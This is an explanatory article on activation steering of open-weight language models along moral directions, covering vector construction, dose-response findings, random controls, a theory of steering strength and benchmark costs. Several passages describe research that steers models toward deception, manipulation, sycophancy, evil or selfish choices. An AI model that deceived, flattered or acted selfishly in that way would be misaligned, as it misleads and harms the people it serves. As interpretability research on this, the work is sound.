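# Side effects and limits of steering language models along moral directions

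## What is steering along a moral direction?

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while the model runs, without changing its weights or the user's prompt. It adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the numbers the model computes on the way to its next word. The vector points along a moral direction if it comes from a moral contrast, such as scenes of cruelty set against scenes of bad table manners. Adding this vector usually makes concern about cruelty more prominent in the model's answers, and subtracting it usually does the opposite.

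*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with the two older ways of adapting a trained model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the activations the model computes from that input. Steering needs no retraining, and an operator can choose how much of the vector to add or switch it off at once. But it requires access to the model's internals, so the moral-steering studies use open-weight models, with roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters.

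### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta that several of these studies use, each list has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Each layer computes an adjustment, partly from the token's own list and partly from the lists of earlier tokens, and adds it to the token's list. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process.

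An activation can be pictured as an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Steering rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept such as sentiment or truthfulness corresponds to a direction in this space. If so, moving an activation along that direction should strengthen the concept in the later layers' computations. The hypothesis probably does not hold for every concept, layer and model. Ostermann and colleagues rely on a weaker version, in which approximately linear structure is common and stable enough for steering to have predictable effects.

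### Building the vector

The clearest moral example comes from Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They started from a published set of one-sentence scenarios, expanded it with a language model, and had human experts check the additions. This gave them 242 scenarios about care and harm, and 216 about breaches of ordinary social convention. Two such groups make up a contrast set, and the rest is arithmetic:

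1. Run every scenario through the model and record the activation of its last token at one chosen layer.
2. Average the activations of the care scenarios (group A), and separately those of the convention scenarios (group B).
3. Subtract one average from the other: v = mean(A) − mean(B).
4. Divide v by its own length, so that its length becomes one.
5. While the model processes a new prompt, multiply v by the steering strength, alpha, and add the result to the activation h at the same layer: h' = h + alpha v.

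A negative alpha pushes the other way.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. The care scenarios average (33, −20) and the convention scenarios average (30, −24). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. A new prompt produces the activation (32, −24). With alpha at 8, steering adds (4.8, 6.4) to get (36.8, −17.6), and every later layer works with the altered numbers.

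Averaging removes what is peculiar to single scenarios, but it leaves any systematic difference between the two groups, whether or not the researchers intended it. If the care scenarios were gloomier than the others, for example, the vector would represent gloom as well as care. Yu and colleagues checked their scenarios for such differences. The care scenarios averaged 14.1 words and the convention scenarios 11.9. On an automatic sentiment scale from −1 to 1, the care scenarios scored −0.07 and the convention scenarios +0.01. These differences are small, but the check covers only length and tone.

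Steering also requires choosing a layer. For each moral concern, Yu and colleagues tried every layer and kept the one where behaviour changed most steeply with alpha, provided that a straight line fitted the relationship well.

### Where the method came from

The idea predates today's language models. Ostermann and colleagues trace it to image generators of the 2010s, where shifting along one internal direction could change a facial expression, and to a "sentiment neuron" found in a text model in 2017. The current method emerged in three works from 2023.

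In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) steered GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using only a single pair of prompts. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then continued a prompt that began "I hate you because" with a declaration of affection. In their example with "Love" alone, the model still produced insults.

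In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) extended this work to honesty, morality, utility and power-seeking. They described adding a direction to stimulate a concept, subtracting it to suppress the concept, and projecting it out, which removes the part of the activation that lies along it. They warned that a direction that is good for reading a concept from a model's activations may be poor for controlling the model.

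The third work, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023, often cited under the first author's earlier surname, Rimsky), replaced the single pair with hundreds to average out noise. Both members of each pair contained the same multiple-choice question but ended in different answer letters, one of which matched the target behaviour. The members therefore differed in letter as well as behaviour, and the activations did cluster by letter. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) restates the method and avoids this problem by ending both members of a pair in the same answer token.

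### Kinds of moral direction

Researchers have built moral directions from quite different contrasts, and the word "moral" covers all of them.

The largest group draws on moral foundations theory, a psychological framework that Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and colleagues developed. It holds that moral judgment rests on several partly distinct concerns, or foundations, each of which evolved in response to a different problem of social life. Care covers suffering and cruelty, fairness covers justice and cheating, loyalty covers allegiance to a group and betrayal of it, authority covers respect for leaders and traditions, and sanctity covers purity and degradation. The theory groups care and fairness as "individualizing" foundations, centred on the person, and the other three as "binding" ones, centred on the group. Some psychologists argue instead that nearly all moral judgment rests on perceived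 harm, and studies across cultures find that the two-way grouping is not stable. Yu and colleagues used the foundations as labels and built one direction for each in 14 models.

Moral directions can also be derived from ethical theories. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, gave a model the same dilemma with two contrasting instructions. One was a neutral request for a decision and reasons, and the other was a request to apply a named theory. The two theories were Kantian deontology, in which whether an act is right depends on the rule behind it, and act utilitarianism, in which it depends only on the resulting welfare.

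Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, looked for a direction that represents how much a case's circumstances sway the model. They paired each dilemma with a rewritten version that spelled out the benefits of breaking a moral rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or turned strangers into family. They gave a pair more weight in the average if the rewrite had raised the model's probability of breaking the rule, so the vector reflects the model's behavior as well as the wording. They tested it only on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

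*Echoes of Deeds* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) derives another direction from a character's past conduct. A model plays a character who must make a decision, such as how much of an accidental €30 credit to return. Before the decision, the prompt recounts an unrelated good, neutral or bad deed by the same character. The vector is the average difference between good and neutral histories. Subtracting it pushed most of the eight models towards the selfish option, even though bad deeds were not used to build it. In seven of the eight models, the layer where past conduct was easiest to read was not the layer selected for steering, which supports the warning about reading and control.

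Other directions represent traits such as honesty or compassion, and some of these come from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers label a feature by examining the texts that activate it most strongly, and they can add its direction to the residual stream. Yu and colleagues found a feature for "empathy and compassion" in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a dictionary of about 131,000 features, of which 64 are active at a time. To steer the model, they summed the ten features closest to each foundation's direction.

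Even a simple idea like "this is a moral matter" can involve two directions. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) separates a direction for stance (approval or disapproval) from one for the category of morality itself. Adding the category direction raised the probability of moral words by 6 to 39 percentage points in prompts about what something was "a matter of". When the model was prompted for a judgment, the same direction did not single out the moral cases. A vector's name is therefore a hypothesis about what it controls, and has to be tested separately.

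### How strong is a push?

An alpha of 2 can be negligible in one model and very strong in another, because activations differ in length by orders of magnitude between models. They also usually grow from the early layers to the late ones. Relative strength accounts for these differences. It is the length of the added vector divided by the usual length of the activation. Yu and colleagues measured this usual length at every layer on 10,000 web documents, while La Cava and Tagarelli measured it on neutral prompts from their own benchmark.

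In the two-number example, the activation (32, −24) has length 40 and the added vector has length 8, so the relative strength r is 8/40, or 0.20. Because the two are at right angles, adding the vector turns the activation by the angle whose tangent is r and multiplies its length by √(1 + r²). At 0.20, the activation turns by about 11 degrees and grows by 2%. Doubling alpha to 16 raises the relative strength to 0.40, which turns the activation by about 22 degrees and lengthens it by 8%.

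| Relative strength | Turn, if at right angles | Growth in length | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3° | 0.1% | Smallest step in the main tests of Yu and colleagues |
| 0.10 | 6° | 0.5% | Common setting of La Cava and Tagarelli |
| 0.20 | 11° | 2% | Upper limit of the main tests of Yu and colleagues |
| 0.40 | 22° | 8% | Upper limit of their tests of general knowledge |
| 10 | 84° | about 900% | Roughly the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector of Turner and colleagues |

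When the vector partly lines up with the activation, adding it lengthens the activation more and turns it less. A vector of relative strength 0.20 that points exactly along the activation lengthens it by 20% and does not turn it. The difference matters because the layers of these models rescale an activation to a standard size before they process it, so its direction carries most of the information. After adding the vector, Sauter and Schirmer rescale the activation to its original length, so that steering only turns it.

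The last row of the table shows how much practice has changed. Turner and colleagues estimated that about 90% of the residual stream at the steered positions then came from the vector rather than the prompt. GPT-2-XL still wrote readable text, though it was angry.

Some studies remain hard to compare even by relative strength. Xu and Sun measure their doses against the length of the original average difference, before step 4 shortens it to one, rather than the length of the activation. Their main doses reach a sixth to a half of that original length. The number of steered tokens also varies, and at equal relative strength, adding the vector at every token is a much larger intervention than adding it at one. Yu and colleagues add it only at the last token of the prompt, La Cava and Tagarelli at every token of the prompt, and Xu and Sun at the last prompt token and each token the model then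 writes.

### Reading the effect

A dose-response curve shows how behaviour changes with steering strength. To plot one, researchers need a way to measure the behaviour as a number, called a readout. Nearly all readouts are one of two kinds.

Option probabilities are the kind of measurement that takes less work to collect. Yu and colleagues had models rate the statements of a moral questionnaire from 1 to 5. They computed the average rating from the probabilities the model gave to the five digits, without waiting for an answer. If the digits 1 to 5 have probabilities of 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10%, the score is 3.0. If steering changes them to 5, 10, 30, 35 and 20%, the score rises to 3.55, even though a single sampled answer might have stayed the same. The method is precise and repeatable, but it can distort results. For example, models can favour a label such as "A" whatever it stands for, so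 La Cava and Tagarelli asked each question three times and rotated the labels.

How large a steering effect looks also depends on whether it is measured in odds or in probability. In one Qwen model, a steering vector multiplied the odds of the moral choice by about 12 but raised its probability by only 0.8 percentage points. This happens when the probability is already close to 100%. For example, a rise from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the odds by about ten, but a user would barely notice the difference.

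In the other family, the model writes freely and a judge, usually another language model, scores the text. Xu and Sun had a 27-billion-parameter model award up to two points on each of three criteria: whether the answer used the theory's standard, applied it to the situation, and based its conclusion on it. The same judge scored factual accuracy and coherence and flagged refusals. This method is closer to what users see, and it can catch damage that doesn't show up in option probabilities. But the scores also reflect the judge's own habits, so Xu and Sun had a second judge, from a different company, rescore part of the material.

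The two readouts can give conflicting results for the same vector. Panickssery and colleagues report that GPT-4's ratings of free answers moved the intended way for all seven behaviours they steered, including sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. But in the multiple-choice test of their 13-billion-parameter model, adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the average probability of the sycophantic option, from 0.63 to 0.60.

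### Random controls

Any large enough disturbance to a model's activations will change what it writes, so a shift in moral answers after steering could come from the size of the added vector alone. Researchers usually check for this with a random control. They draw a random vector, scale it to the same length as the moral vector, add it in the same place and take the same measurement. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so it disturbs the model while adding almost none of the intended moral content.

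Turner and colleagues ran an early version of this test, comparing an anger vector with a random vector of the same length. The random vector changed next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did but left the character of the text largely the same, which is a reason not to judge a vector by how much it changes those probabilities. Random vectors are just as useful as a control for side effects. At a relative strength of 0.10, La Cava and Tagarelli's past-conduct vector lowered scores on general benchmarks by 0.92% on average, and random vectors of equal length lowered them by 0.95%, so a loss of that size is not evidence that the vector's moral content did any harm.

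However, random vectors are a lenient comparison. Turner and colleagues found that a random vector did not disrupt the model's text, but a vector built from meaningless keystrokes and scaled to a similar length did. Directions that come from real activations seem to affect the model more than arbitrary ones, whatever they represent. Outperforming a random vector therefore shows that a vector does more than add noise, but not which concept is responsible. For that reason, La Cava and Tagarelli also compare their vector with one built from pleasant but morally irrelevant events, and Xu and Sun compare the vector for each ethical theory with the vector for its rival.

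## How does moral behaviour change as steering gets stronger?

At low strengths, steering along a moral direction shifts a model's answers steadily, often nearly in proportion to the strength. Further increases have less additional effect, and eventually the text becomes incoherent and the intended behaviour fades too. Three studies have measured the effect of low strengths for moral directions, but the evidence about higher strengths comes mostly from theory and from steering other kinds of behaviour.

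### Ratings on a moral questionnaire

Yu and colleagues ran the largest of the three studies, using seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They steered both the base version of each model, which is trained only to predict text, and the instruct version, which is trained further to follow instructions. This gave 14 models, each tested on five moral foundations, for a total of 70 cases.

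In each case they applied seven relative strengths: −0.20, −0.10, −0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20. At each strength they recorded the model's average rating of the statements about that foundation in the MFQ-2, a moral questionnaire separate from the scenarios used to build the vectors. They fitted a straight line to the seven averages. In 68 of the 70 cases, the line sloped in the intended direction and accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the averages. The two exceptions were care and authority in the instruct version of Qwen3-30B.

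The slope of the line shows how responsive a foundation is. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each unit of alpha raised the score by these amounts:

| Foundation | Points per unit of alpha |
|---|---|
| Care | 0.239 |
| Fairness | 0.191 |
| Sanctity | 0.187 |
| Loyalty | 0.081 |
| Authority | 0.041 |

A push of the same length therefore moved care almost six times as far as authority. To compare models, Yu and colleagues convert the slopes to relative strength, which gives a slope of 1.42 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a whole. Even a very regular response can be small. At the strongest setting, 0.20, Llama's score moves by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The score of the instruct version of Mistral-7B, with a slope of 2.62, moves by about half a point, and that of its base version, with a slope of 0.13, by less than 0.03.

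Instruction training made the Llama and Mistral models easier to steer but the Qwen models two to four times harder. So instruction training does not consistently make models easier or harder to steer along moral directions.

A flat curve can also result from how the vector was built. Yu and colleagues repeated the test in four models with vectors built from sparse-autoencoder features. These vectors had steeper slopes than the ordinary ones in 17 of 20 cases, and in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they clearly shifted loyalty and authority. Yu and colleagues suggest that instruction training merges these two concerns with the model's representation of social convention, so subtracting the convention scenarios would remove part of what the vector is supposed to capture. This explanation is a conjecture, but the result shows that the low slopes for loyalty and authority are not a fixed limit of the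 model.

### Choices in dilemmas

Sauter and Schirmer measured decisions rather than ratings of statements, and only in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their outcome is the context shift, which is how much a persuasive circumstance in a dilemma raises the model's probability of breaking a moral rule. They built each vector from 106 dilemmas and tested it on 32 held-out ones, setting alpha to every whole number from −5 to 5. They put each dilemma to the model 60 times, using three phrasings, two orders of the options and ten repetitions of each combination, and counted the answers. Counting answers is closer to ordinary use than measuring the probabilities of the options.

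Each unit of alpha raised the context shift by 2.2 percentage points when the circumstance was a spelled-out benefit, by 2.6 points when it was vivid suffering, and by 1.7 points when it was a family tie. All three estimates are well above zero. The 95% interval for family ties, for example, is 1.4 to 1.9 points.

The fitted lines also show how much steering would cancel each circumstance's effect. Without steering, the line for spelled-out benefits shows a shift of 8.9 points, and it reaches zero at an alpha of about −4. The line for vivid suffering starts at only 2.4 points and reaches zero at about −1. At −5 it is at −10.6 points, so the model is less willing to break the rule when the suffering is described vividly than in the plain dilemma. An operator trying to make a model ignore emotional appeals could easily make it react against them instead.

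La Cava and Tagarelli tested more models and a wider range of steering strengths. They steered eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters along the direction for a character's past conduct, and measured the probability the models gave to the most moral of three actions. They built the vector from 180 pairs of a history and a decision, chose the layer and strength with another 60, and tested the effect on a final 120.

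At a relative strength of 0.10, adding the vector raised the probability of the moral action by up to 17.1 percentage points (in Gemma 2 2B), and subtracting it lowered the probability by up to 16.4 points (in Gemma 2 9B). The change was statistically significant in 14 of 16 tests, one for each direction of steering in each of eight models.

In one of their test items, a character called Casey can hold a friend's place in a queue for 30 minutes, for 15 minutes or not at all. Gemma 2 2B gave the full 30 minutes a probability of 30.3% before steering, 99.5% with the vector added and 0.9% with it subtracted. This item was unusually responsive, since the model's average gain was 17.1 points.

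They also looked for the best strength for each model, by which they meant the one that maximised the weaker of the two effects on the 60 selection pairs. On the test pairs, these strengths had the following effects:

| Model | Relative strength | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.15 | +22.4 points | −11.1 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.25 | +20.6 | −25.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | +5.7 | −5.3 |
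| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.25 | +7.0 | −12.1 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.10 | +1.9 | −1.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.20 | +5.2 | −6.2 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.10 | +9.0 | −12.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.15 | +0.5 | −7.9 |

Models respond differently to steering at the same relative strength. At 0.10, Ministral 8B's score moved about five times as far as OLMo 2 1B's in one direction and more than eight times as far in the other. The effect is also often larger in one direction than the other. Adding the vector barely changed Qwen 2.5 7B's score, but subtracting it lowered the score by almost 8 points.

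The number of steered tokens also made a large difference. Subtracting the vector at 0.10 lowered the moral choice in Gemma 2 9B by 16.4 points when La Cava and Tagarelli steered every token, but by 3.5 points when they steered only the last token of the prompt. They chose a separate direction and layer for the last-token test, so the comparison is not exact.

### How linear is the response?

Yu and colleagues found a straight-line relationship in 68 of 70 cases. This is the best evidence that moral behaviour changes in proportion to steering strength, but several features of the study's design make it weaker than it looks.

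They considered only layers where a straight line fitted well, so the figure of 68 counts the cases in which at least one layer responded in a nearly straight line and does not describe a typical layer. They note that without this requirement, the procedure would sometimes have picked one of the first two layers, where the line fitted worse. They also chose the layer and measured its slope on the same questionnaire, so the slopes are likely to be somewhat higher than on new questions.

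The standard for a good fit was also lenient, because a straight line through seven points can account for 90% of the variation even when the response is clearly curved. Suppose a score rises by 0.46, 0.76 and 0.96 points at strengths of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, and falls by the same amounts at the matching negative strengths. Increasing the strength from 0 to 0.05 then has more than twice the effect of increasing it from 0.10 to 0.20, but a straight line accounts for 94% of the variation, so this response would pass. The actual fits were often better than the minimum. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the lines for care, fairness and sanctity accounted for more than 97% of the variation.

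Yu and colleagues also tested only a narrow range of steering strengths, stopping at 0.20 to avoid harming the models' general abilities. Almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range. They list the questionnaire format and the reliance on option probabilities among the study's limitations.

The other two studies do not settle the matter. Sauter and Schirmer fitted a statistical model that assumes a straight line, so their slopes show that the context shift rises with alpha, but not whether it rises evenly. Their method also guarantees that the curve eventually flattens, because their rescaling means steering can only turn an activation towards the vector. Once the activation points in almost the same direction as the vector, a larger alpha changes it very little.

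La Cava and Tagarelli describe their curves as "graded but nonlinear", and in their results the effect grew proportionally less than the steering strength. In Gemma 2 2B, increasing the strength by half, from 0.10 to 0.15, increased the gain by less than a third, from 17.1 to 22.4 points. In Gemma 2 9B, multiplying the strength by 2.5 multiplied the loss by only about 1.6, from 16.4 to 25.6 points. They kept only layers where the effect did not shrink between 0.05 and 0.10, which favoured a rising curve. But they selected those layers on separate pairs, so the effects on the test pairs are a fair measure.

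The safest conclusion is that nearly every model has a layer where weak steering changes moral ratings nearly in proportion to its strength. An operator can use this near-linear relationship to estimate the effect of a strength between two tested ones, but extending it beyond the tested range is unsafe.

### Why odds and probabilities disagree

Whether a response looks straight, or even large, also depends on the scale on which it is measured. In the earlier Qwen example, La Cava and Tagarelli added the past-conduct vector to Qwen 2.5 7B at 0.10, which multiplied the odds by 12.1 but raised the probability by only 0.8 points.

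The odds of a choice are its probability divided by the probability of everything else, so a choice with a probability of 80% has odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4. If steering multiplies the odds by k, a starting probability p becomes

p' = kp / (1 − p + kp).

With k at 12.1, the result depends almost entirely on the starting point:

| Starting probability | Odds before | Odds after | New probability | Gain |
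|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0101 | 0.122 | 10.9% | 9.9 points |
| 50% | 1 | 12.1 | 92.4% | 42.4 points |
| 99% | 99 | 1,198 | 99.9% | 0.9 points |

A model that starts at 50% goes from undecided to nearly certain, while one that starts at 99% can gain at most one point.

In Qwen, subtracting the vector divided the odds by 11.2 but lowered the probability by only 2.6 points on average. If every item had started at 99%, the probability would have fallen to 89.8%, a loss of more than 9 points. Qwen's answers were therefore probably more extreme than that on most items, close to 0% or 100%. The small change in probability depends as much on these 120 test items as on the vector, and the same vector could have a large effect on dilemmas where Qwen is undecided.

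Researchers often use the logarithm of the odds, because multiplying the odds by a constant adds a constant to their logarithm. Qwen's log odds rose by 2.497 on average, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by e^2.497, or about 12.1. For a small change in log odds, the change in probability is roughly p(1 − p) times as large. Since p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and about 0.01 at 99%, the same small increase in log odds raises the probability about 25 times as much at 50% as at 99%.

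Whether the effect of steering looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it. If each unit of alpha adds the same amount to the log odds, the log odds follow a straight line, but the probability follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest at 50% and nearly flat close to 0% and 100%. Ratings from 1 to 5 must also flatten if steering is strong enough, because they can't go below 1 or above 5. Probability is better for judging what users will notice, while log odds can reveal movement in a model whose answers have not visibly changed yet.

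### Stronger steering

When steering is already strong, increasing it further can produce less of the intended behaviour. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested this on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. The behaviours fell into five groups: personas such as a pirate or a vegan advocate, personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception and manipulation, style such as punctuation, and public figures such as Marie Curie. None is a moral foundation, and the misaligned behaviours are the most closely related to morality.

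For each behaviour, they wrote five instructions that called for it and five that called for its opposite or for neutral behaviour, and paired each instruction with 20 questions. The vector was the average difference in activations at layer 15. They steered at strengths (alpha) from 1 to 20 and had GPT-4.1 separately score the answers from 0 to 100 for strength of the behaviour, coherence, and relevance to the question.

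The score for the intended behaviour rose at first, peaked at a low to moderate steering strength (alpha) and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell steadily as alpha grew and approached zero at the highest settings. A few behaviours, mostly matters of style, did benefit from stronger steering.

Bas and Novak report that misaligned behaviours and personality traits peaked lower and faded earlier than personas and style. In their comparison of steering with prompting, however, personality traits averaged 90.8 under steering and personas only 67.1. The evidence therefore supports the common shape of the curve better than it supports any ranking of the groups.

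The peak is also hard to predict. The behaviour score had almost no correlation (−0.05) with how sharply the two sets of examples used to build the vector differed. The number of examples seemed to matter more. For the vegan persona, a vector built from more examples tolerated a higher alpha before the answers collapsed. Because these alphas multiply vectors of different lengths, they don't show where the peaks would fall on the scale of relative strength, or whether any of them lies below 0.20.

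The decline is easy to miss when it is measured by option probabilities. A judge who reads a garbled answer will find little honesty or compassion in it. But Yu and colleagues' method divides all the probability among the digits 1 to 5, so it produces a rating even if the model would otherwise have written something else.

La Cava and Tagarelli used several checks to guard against this. The permitted labels had to keep at least 95% of the probability they had before steering. The model also had to avoid falling back on one letter. Because the labels were rotated, a model that consistently chose the same action would give different letters, so repeating one letter could mean the model was broken. Llama 3.2 3B failed the letter check when they subtracted the vector at 0.20, so its figure of −5.3 points in the table above may partly reflect faulty answers. At still higher strengths, the curve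 for Gemma 2 9B levelled off, and Gemma 2 2B overshot.

### A theory of steering strength

Why would the response first rise, then level off, and finally collapse? Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived much of this pattern mathematically. Modern language models are too complicated for a full analysis, so they used a simplified model with these assumptions:

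- Every concept is a set of tokens. The sets are equally large, and no token belongs to two of them.
- The text so far, called the context, contains tokens from only one concept. A possible next token has one probability if it belongs to that concept and a lower one if it does not.
- The model has no layers. It stores a separate list of numbers, h, for each context, and multiplies it by a single matrix, W, to get a score for every possible next token.
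- Training has worked perfectly, so the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in its training data.

The paper acknowledges that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of words. For instance, a sentence can be about fairness without containing any typical fairness word. The simplified model does, however, give exact formulas.

The steering vector v is again a difference of averages, here between contexts with the concept and contexts without it. Adding alpha v to h changes each token's score by alpha times a fixed number. Apart from a constant that is the same for all tokens and cancels out, this number is M, the token's average log probability in the contexts with the concept minus its average log probability in those without. M is high for tokens that are typical of the concept. The steered probability of a token z is then

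p(z) × e^(alpha × M(z)), divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens.

For example, suppose a vocabulary has only three words. "Kind" has an M of 2, "help" has an M of 1 and "table" has an M of 0. Before steering, their probabilities are 1%, 9% and 90%, respectively. "Kind" and "help" belong to the concept.

| Alpha | "kind" | "help" | "table" | Both concept words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
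| 0 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 6.1% | 20.1% | 73.9% | 26.1% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 31.5% | 42.6% | 57.4% |
| 4 | 83.7% | 13.8% | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 6 | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The probability of "help" rises at first, then falls almost to zero as "kind" replaces it. A token's probability rises only while its M is above the average M of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and steering keeps raising that average. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens rise and fall in this way, and that tokens outside the concept peak earlier than those inside it. Only the tokens with the highest M keep rising. The combined probability of the concept's tokens follows an S-shaped curve, as the last column shows. Stronger steering therefore makes the concept more likely but concentrates its probability on fewer words.

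The theory also covers the damage to the model. Its measure is cross-entropy, a standard loss that grows as a model gets worse at predicting text. For small strengths, the increase in loss is approximately

½ × V × alpha²,

where V is the variance of M among the tokens the model might write next, averaged over all contexts. There is no term in plain alpha, because a perfectly trained model sits at the lowest point of the loss, and the ground around a lowest point is nearly level. Doubling a small alpha therefore roughly doubles the change in behaviour but quadruples the damage. This is a good argument for weak steering, though it depends on the assumption of perfect training, and the loss on general text is only a stand-in for the skills that benchmarks measure.

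The square law holds only when alpha is near zero. For very large strengths, Taimeskhanov and colleagues dropped the simplified model and analysed a transformer, the layered design that current language models use. Each layer rescales its input, so what it adds to the residual stream stays bounded however large alpha becomes. The steering vector's contribution grows with alpha and eventually outweighs everything else. The final rescaling then leaves only the vector's direction, so the next-token probabilities no longer depend on the prompt and the loss stops growing. This result assumes that the operator steers every token of the prompt.

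The researchers tested these predictions on 11 real models and 12 concepts, including evil, lying and sycophancy. At each strength, they sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts, and another model judged whether the concept was present. The resulting curves were mostly S-shaped. In the exceptions, punctuation marks became the most likely tokens over part of the range and the text degenerated. On a million tokens of web text, the loss was U-shaped around zero steering strength and levelled off at high strengths, as predicted. When they steered towards evil with an alpha of 200, the most likely next tokens included "horrifying", "murderous" and "deadly".

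An S-curve stays high once it has risen, whereas Bas and Novak found a decline. The difference is probably due to the scoring. A judge deciding only whether evil is present may accept a string of murderous words, but one rating how well an answer displays a trait will give the same string a lower score. Moral steering needs the stricter scoring, because a model that answers every question by repeating "compassion" has not become more compassionate in any useful sense.

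Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend choosing a strength in two steps. The operator first finds the highest strength at which the output is still varied and still depends on the prompt. The operator then picks the strength within that limit that brings out the concept most while keeping the loss below a set threshold. This shortens the search, but the strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the context, so a fixed strength will be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others.

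## What does moral steering cost in knowledge and fluency?

At relative strengths up to 0.20, steering along a moral direction lowers most models' scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests by less than one percentage point. Steering along random vectors of the same length seems to lower scores about as much. Longer text degrades more easily, and a steered model can score nearly as well as before on a knowledge test while its written answers repeat themselves or stray from the question. Researchers have measured this kind of damage mostly for personas, writing styles and other non-moral behaviours, so moral steering's effect on fluency is much less certain than its effect on knowledge.

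### Knowledge tests

MMLU is a standard knowledge test with four-option questions in 57 subjects. Yu and colleagues tested 11 of their 14 models on 2,000 of these questions, leaving out the three largest base models to save computing time. They steered each model at its selected layer and took the most probable of the letters A to D as its answer. Each question accounts for 0.05 percentage points of the score, so a loss of 2.25 points means 45 fewer correct answers.

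The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for six of the models. The last row comes from the separate test with sparse-autoencoder features, which stopped at 0.20.

| Model | Unsteered | −0.40 | −0.20 | +0.20 | +0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 79.10% | −0.15 | −0.20 | +0.10 | +0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 62.90% | −2.85 | −0.60 | −0.30 | −0.70 |
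| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 70.40% | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 68.90% | −5.20 | −2.15 | +0.05 | −1.30 |
| Mistral-7B-Base | 56.40% | −4.65 | −1.85 | −2.25 | −4.35 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 26.45% | +0.25 | +0.85 | −0.80 | +0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, sparse features | 65.20% | – | −3.40 | −3.45 | – |

With ordinary vectors, no model lost more than 2.25 points at strengths up to 0.20, and nine of the 11 lost less than one point. Subtracting the vector at 0.40 lowered the scores of the two 7-billion-parameter base models by 5.20 and 4.65 points, but their instruct versions barely changed. Yu and colleagues think instruction training may store information more redundantly, so that steering along one direction disturbs less of it, but they did not test this.

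Subtracting the vector from Qwen2.5-7B-Base at strengths of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 lowered its exam score by 0.95, 2.15, 3.45 and 5.20 points, so the drop was nearly proportional to the strength. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, by contrast, doubling a small strength quadruples the damage. Their theory is about loss on running text rather than exam scores, so these figures do not refute it, but they are a reason not to assume that weak steering does almost no damage.

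At 0.20, sparse features lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with at most 0.6 for the ordinary vector. The other three models in that test lost 1.3 points or less. Llama's larger loss came with a larger moral effect, since these features also moved loyalty and authority. The same Llama model's unsteered accuracy differs by 2.3 points between the two tests, which is more than most of the losses in the table, so small differences between rows mean little.

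The flat row for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct is not evidence of robustness, because its score starts at 26.45% and has little room to fall before reaching the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model's base version scored 76.25% in the sparse-feature test, so the instruct version probably has the knowledge too, but the scoring method fails to detect it. One likely reason is that the instruct version normally begins its answers with something other than a bare letter. It also accounted for both failures among the 70 questionnaire cases, which used a similar scoring method.

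Yu and colleagues give one figure for each model and steering strength, so their results cannot show whether steering towards sanctity, for example, reduces knowledge or fluency more than steering towards care.

### Losses on moral questions

Sauter and Schirmer report that their steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lost 1 to 3 points across MMLU, HellaSwag and ETHICS. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and ETHICS is a benchmark of moral questions.

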